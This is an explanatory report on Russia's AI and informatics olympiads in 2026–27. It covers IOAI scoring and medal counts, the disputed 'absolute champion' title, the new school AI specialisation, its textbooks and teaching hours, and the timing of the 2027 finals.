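Like IOAI, the All-Russian AI Olympiad has two individual six-hour rounds, so it gives students some practice for the international contest. It is also hard to win. Nikita Pudovkin, one of the gold medallists in Astana, was only a prize-winner in the national contest three months later. Between August and November he had also moved from a lyceum in Volgograd to a school in Moscow, the kind of move that organisers in Sverdlovsk complain about.

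#### How IOAI scores its contestants

Most IOAI problems have no single right answer, so the jury needs a way to compare models. Under the contest rules of IOAI (2025), each problem is worth 100 points. A contestant's result S, such as a model's accuracy, becomes

score = 100 × (S − B) / (M − B),

where B is the result of a simple baseline solution. M is either 90 per cent of the scientific committee's own result or the best result by any contestant, whichever is higher.

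A contestant's score can depend on how well the strongest rival does. In an invented example, the baseline is right 60 per cent of the time, the committee's solution 80 per cent and the best contestant's 78 per cent. M is 78, because the best contestant's result is higher than 90 per cent of the committee's, which is 72. A student whose model is right 72 per cent of the time gets 100 × 12/18, or about 67 points. If nobody had done better than 72 per cent, the same model would have earned 100.

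Medals also depend on rank. At least a twelfth of the contestants receive gold, a quarter receive gold or silver, and half receive a medal. TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement by Turkey's state research council, puts the number of students in Astana at 473. If the cut-offs were the same in 2026, there were about 40 golds, and Russia won roughly one in six. There may have been slightly fewer golds, because some countries new to IOAI enter a simplified contest with separate awards.

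The AI Alliance gives a lower figure, saying that the Russians competed against 465 students. The difference equals the size of the Russian team, so the Alliance probably counted only the team's rivals. That does not explain why the Alliance reported 105 countries and TÜBİTAK reported 108.

#### What "absolute champion" means

Russian announcements called the team the "absolute champion" of IOAI for the third year in a row. The phrase is a literal translation of a Russian term for an overall winner. Here it means that, according to the AI Alliance, Russia came first among the countries, ahead of China and Poland.

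IOAI's 2025 rules offer no basis for such a title. Medals depend only on individual scores, and the three highest scorers receive trophies. Teams can also win trophies for the Team Challenge, a separate creative contest, but not for their countries' medals.

DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026), a report from the host country, calls the medal standings unofficial. It uses "absolute champions" for the top three individuals, including a student from Kazakhstan who placed second. By that definition, the title belongs to Gorokhov rather than to Russia.

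The claim to a country title therefore comes from the AI Alliance and Central University, which trained the team. The result is still impressive. All eight of Kazakhstan's students also won medals, but only two won gold, and Kazakhstan came sixth.

### Three titles and one season of the AI track

Russia's run of first places began in August 2024, six months before the ministry ordered the division into tracks. The team placed first again in Beijing in August 2025, with six golds, a silver and a bronze. The AI track held its first school-stage contests that autumn, so it cannot have contributed to either result.

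IOAI's list of participants for 2024, the year of the first title, does not include Russia. It does include "team Letovo", and Letovo is a private school in Moscow. The team that Russian organisers count as the 2024 national team therefore appears to have competed under a school's name, for reasons not given in the regulations.

The new track could have contributed only to the 2026 title, and there is little sign that it did. Russia had already won six of a possible eight golds, so a seventh is a small improvement. The system behind the team also predates the track. In November 2024, Central University and its partners launched a training programme for winners of the All-Russian AI Olympiad, with teachers from T-Bank, Sber and VKontakte, according to www1.ru's *Russian schoolchildren will begin preparing for the International AI Olympiad* (2024).

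The track may matter more in later years. A student who reached its first final in grade 9 could still compete at IOAI in 2027 and 2028. The track also gives students a reason to start early, since they can enter from grade 5, three years before the separate olympiad admits them.

### The informatics team in Tashkent

Russia sends a different team to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, from 9 to 16 August. The four Russian contestants won two golds and two silvers, and Vladislav Zhiganov came second overall. Contestants compete as individuals under IOI's *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024), as they do at IOAI, although each comes with a national team.

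The programming track is the most likely route to this team, because one purpose of the state olympiad is to select national teams. But it is unclear how much the results of the spring 2026 final counted, or what further selection followed. For IOAI, by contrast, Central University's criteria give the exact value of each diploma.

None of the four IOI contestants was on the IOAI team. Doing both would have been very difficult because the contest in Astana ended only a day or two before the one in Tashkent began. The IOI team was more concentrated geographically, with three students from schools in Moscow and one from St Petersburg.

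### The Asia-Pacific contest in 2027

In April 2027, Central University and the AI Alliance will host the Asia-Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, another of IOAI's regional contests. Students will compete in Russia and at official sites in other participating countries. The AI Alliance says this will be the first time a country has hosted the contest on its own territory, because earlier competition took place online.

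The Alliance describes the 2026 contest, which China organised, as the first. But IOAI's regulations date the first Asia-Pacific olympiad to 2024/25, so Russia may be hosting the third rather than the second. Countries can use the regional contests as official qualifiers for IOAI. It is unclear whether Russia will choose its 2027 team this way or through the Northern Eurasia contest again.

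## The school course of September 2026 and the second olympiad season

The AI specialisation that Sergey Kravtsov announced in May 2026 was for high school students taking informatics at the advanced level. They would learn how neural networks work and how to check an AI model's answers for mistakes. Kravtsov said the specialisation had grown out of the olympiad track and the ministry might later extend it to more students, according to www1.ru. In late July he confirmed that teaching would begin on 1 September, according to РИА Дагестан's *Школьники с 1 сентября начнут изучать профиль «Искусственный интеллект»* (2026).

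### How much was new

The change in September was probably modest. Advanced informatics already included some machine learning, data analysis and AI, as Samylkina, Kostenko and Volynchuk (2026) explain in *Revision of the Computer Science subject*, an article about the new national standard for grades 10 and 11. On 6 August Russia's Ministry of Education announced that students would "continue" to study AI in informatics lessons. At the basic level they would learn what AI and machine learning are and where people use them. Advanced students would also cover typical data-analysis tasks and the principles and limits of AI. It is unclear what advanced informatics teachers had to change on 1 September.

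The larger change comes in September 2027, when the new standard takes effect. According to Russia's Ministry of Education, high school students will then be able to study the basics of machine learning, how to build and train neural networks, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. This will be too late for students competing in the 2026/27 olympiad.

Kravtsov's account of the specialisation's origins is only partly convincing, since the advanced course covered some of the same subject matter before the track existed. A draft of the 2027 standard was also public by early January 2026, before the AI track's first regional round, so the track's later rounds cannot have inspired it.

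The olympiad did influence the standard. Samylkina and her colleagues write that the old treatment of computer networks was too shallow for students hoping to enter university through the information security track, so the new standard requires practical skills. They also expect the new AI requirements to help students prepare for the AI track.

### Hours

How much students learn about AI at school depends largely on whether they take informatics at the basic or the advanced level. The engineering lyceum in Novosibirsk drew up programmes for both in 2025. *Рабочая программа по ИНФОРМАТИКЕ для 10 и 11 классов, базовый уровень* (Муль, 2025) allots the basic course one lesson a week in grades 10 and 11, a total of 68 hours. *Рабочая программа по ИНФОРМАТИКЕ для 10 и 11 классов, углубленный уровень* (Муль, 2025) allots the advanced course four lessons a week, a total of 272 hours.

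Samylkina and her colleagues recommend that schools favour the advanced level, with two hours a week in grades 7 to 9 and four in grades 10 and 11. But they describe it as a course for students preparing for IT degrees. Students whose school offers only the basic level would miss the specialisation. It is unclear how many schools began teaching it in September.

Even at the advanced level, AI shares 136 hours a year with many other topics. Under the new standard, students also learn about operating systems, networks, databases, websites, digital signatures, and sound and video editing. By comparison, Sverdlovsk's preparation course for its programming finalists alone lasted 70 hours.

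The basic course has even less time, at one hour a week. Under the standard, it no longer covers the Hamming code, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data, because students had no time to practise it. It now covers using ready-made AI tools for routine schoolwork, without programming. This is useful for most students but would hardly help anyone in the olympiad.

### Textbooks and teachers

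In order No. 973, the ministry added the series *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* to the federal list of textbooks. It has separate books for grades 5–6, 7–8 and 9, whose students are younger than those the specialisation was meant for. Companies in the AI Alliance, which also helps train Russia's IOAI team, wrote the series with the publisher Prosveshchenie, according to AI Alliance (2026). The books come with videos, quizzes and a website where students can do exercises with Russian generative AI models without logging in. High school students may get more material later, since the ministry said in November that a new state informatics textbook would have sections on AI.

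Some of the companies behind the series also sell AI. The Alliance's members include Sber and Yandex. Its chair, a senior executive at Sber, suggested that keen students could go on to build their own programs with Sber's GigaChat model. Samylkina and her colleagues also recommend GigaChat and YandexGPT for lessons, because students can use simple versions without registering. The companies have a clear interest in students getting used to their products, though the textbooks may be good.

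The ministry has prepared written guidelines for teachers, and the textbooks come with their own. These can help a teacher plan lessons, but a teacher who has never trained a model would need more than a guide to help students with the regional data problems.

Equipment should be less of a problem. Samylkina and her colleagues suggest PyTorch and TensorFlow, two free libraries for building neural networks, and Jupyter Notebook, a free program for writing and running code in small steps. Small models run on ordinary computers, but large ones need faster hardware.

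The paper also reports that students in Moscow could meet the new advanced requirements. The researchers monitored students from the city's schools in two IT education projects at Moscow Pedagogical State University, and concluded from work with specialised classes that students could build simple chatbots and recommendation systems. The paper gives no test scores, and because these students had chosen IT and had a university to help them, the results are a poor guide to how an ordinary school would manage. The work was part of a research project that the education ministry commissioned.

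### What students could learn in class

The new advanced course will match the second regional round of the AI track quite well. Students should know three standard tasks in data analysis: classification (sorting items into known classes), clustering (finding groups in unlabelled data) and regression (predicting a number). In the first season, that round had one problem of each kind: the Martian records, the unlabelled groups and the Moscow rents. Students will also have to collect and clean data, choose a model and interpret the results, which is most of the work in the rent problem.

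The first regional round was mostly mathematics, and informatics lessons help much less with that. The table lists some of the skills students needed and where they could learn them once the new standard takes effect.

| Skill | Where students needed it | Where they could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data and fitting a model | Regional stage, second round | Advanced informatics |
| Finding groups in data | Regional stage, second round | Advanced informatics |
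| Programming with lists, queues and trees | Programming problems | Advanced informatics, with extra practice |
| Remainders, probability and finding a minimum | School stage to first regional round | Mathematics lessons and a mathematics club |
| Improving a baseline solution | Regional stage, second round | Past papers and online contests |
| Fooling an image-recognition model | IOAI | A training camp or private study |

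The advanced course also includes filtering images with a convolution matrix. A student who had done this would probably notice that the "Convolution filter" problem in Sverdlovsk was only matrix multiplication.

Doing well in a contest still takes much more than doing an exercise in class. Samylkina and her colleagues write that students can build AI systems by following a model example. In the olympiad, students have to work out for themselves why a simple solution performs badly and improve it within a few hours. Samylkina and her colleagues seem to accept that lessons alone are not enough, because they advise schools to use time outside lessons to prepare students for the four tracks. For larger projects, they suggest working with universities and technology centres.

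Students without a suitable school or club have some free options. In 2025, Russia's digital ministry offered online courses in AI, data analysis and Python to students in grades 8 to 11 through its "Code of the Future" project, according to a circular to parents. The providers included Yandex and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. All the courses were for beginners, so they could prepare a student to start on past olympiad papers but probably not to reach the final.

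The course and the olympiad also have different aims. Checking an AI model's answers for errors is central to Kravtsov's description of the specialisation, but the first season's problems hardly tested it. The Moscow problem about a chatbot that misread a power as a product, for example, was really about divisors.

### A separate course for every school

The ministry has also planned a separate AI course for all schools, and it changed its description of the course several times in 2026. On 6 August Kravtsov ruled out a separate compulsory subject. Later that month he backed the idea of an extracurricular programme on using AI.

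On 9 October he announced a course called "Artificial intelligence and information security". According to Петрова's *Курс по ИИ станет обязательным для учеников 5–11-х классов* (2026), schools would pilot it from the second quarter of the school year, and it would become compulsory for grades 5 to 11 in 2027/28. A month later, Ведомости's *Кравцов объявил о введении курса по ИИ в школах с 1 сентября* (2026) described it as an extracurricular course that the ministry planned to introduce in all schools. Both could be right if schools have to offer the course outside normal lessons, but it would still be unclear whether students have to attend.

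In October, Kravtsov said that some AI would be taught in technology, biology and safety lessons as well as in informatics. Under the new standard, all students in grades 10 and 11 will have to learn to use AI in their studies and everyday life, according to РИА Новости's *Все старшеклассники с 2027 года будут осваивать искусственный интеллект* (2026). These changes may interest more students in the AI track, but advanced informatics will remain much closer to what the contest requires.

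### The second season

The second season began in May 2026 with the invitational stage, which included an AI round. In Moscow, the school stage was under way by 11 September and was due to run until 25 October.

Students in the second season had a major advantage over those in the first because they could practise on papers and worked solutions from earlier rounds. This probably helped them more than the September specialisation, which had barely started when the school stage began.

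In early September, Russia's Ministry of Education also amended the olympiad's rules, increasing the penalties for cheating and banning students from entering the same stage twice in the same subject in one school year. Informatics is a single subject, so read literally, the ban prevents a student who has entered the school stage in programming from also entering it in AI. This would give the one-track rule a firmer basis than the ministry's letter of September 2025, although the ministry may have meant other cases, such as students sitting the same contest twice.

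It is unclear how many students chose the AI track in autumn 2026, but newcomers may find it harder to reach the 2027 final because 2026 diploma holders who are still at school can go straight to it. The first season had no returning diploma holders. If the AI track awarded 140 diplomas, the upper estimate for an equal share, and spread them evenly across the three grades, about 90 holders could return. They would take nearly a third of the places in a final of about 310 students. Unless the ministry enlarges the final, this would leave fewer places for students who qualify through the regional stage, which runs from 11 January to 27 February 2027.

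### Two cities in April 2027

The 2027 informatics finals in programming and AI will take place in St Petersburg from 23 to 29 April, and those in information security and robotics in Moscow from 23 to 30 April. Russia's Ministry of Education set the dates and cities in order No. 845 of 30 November 2026, but its schedule does not list the host institutions. ITMO would be an obvious choice in St Petersburg, since it already hosts the regional stage and Stankevich works there.

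The new dates are about a month later than those ITMO gave for the 2026 final. If the AI track's first regional round is in mid-January again, finalists will have about three months between it and the final instead of two. This would give regions such as Sverdlovsk, which had no preparation course for its first AI finalists, more time to organise one.

The later dates suit some students who compete in more than one subject. The physics final ends on 11 April and the mathematics final on 19 April, leaving three full days before informatics begins. But the finals in astronomy, biology and English overlap with all four informatics tracks, so a student who qualifies in both AI and astronomy will have to choose.

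The timing could also be awkward for students trying to join the IOAI team. In 2026 the organisers announced the team on 12 May, after an online round and a training camp. On the same timetable in 2027, the AI final would end less than two weeks before the announcement, and the online round could fall before or during the final. Late diplomas from the final would matter little, because they carry so few selection points. A clash of dates would be more serious, especially as Russia is also due to host the Asia-Pacific AI olympiad in April.
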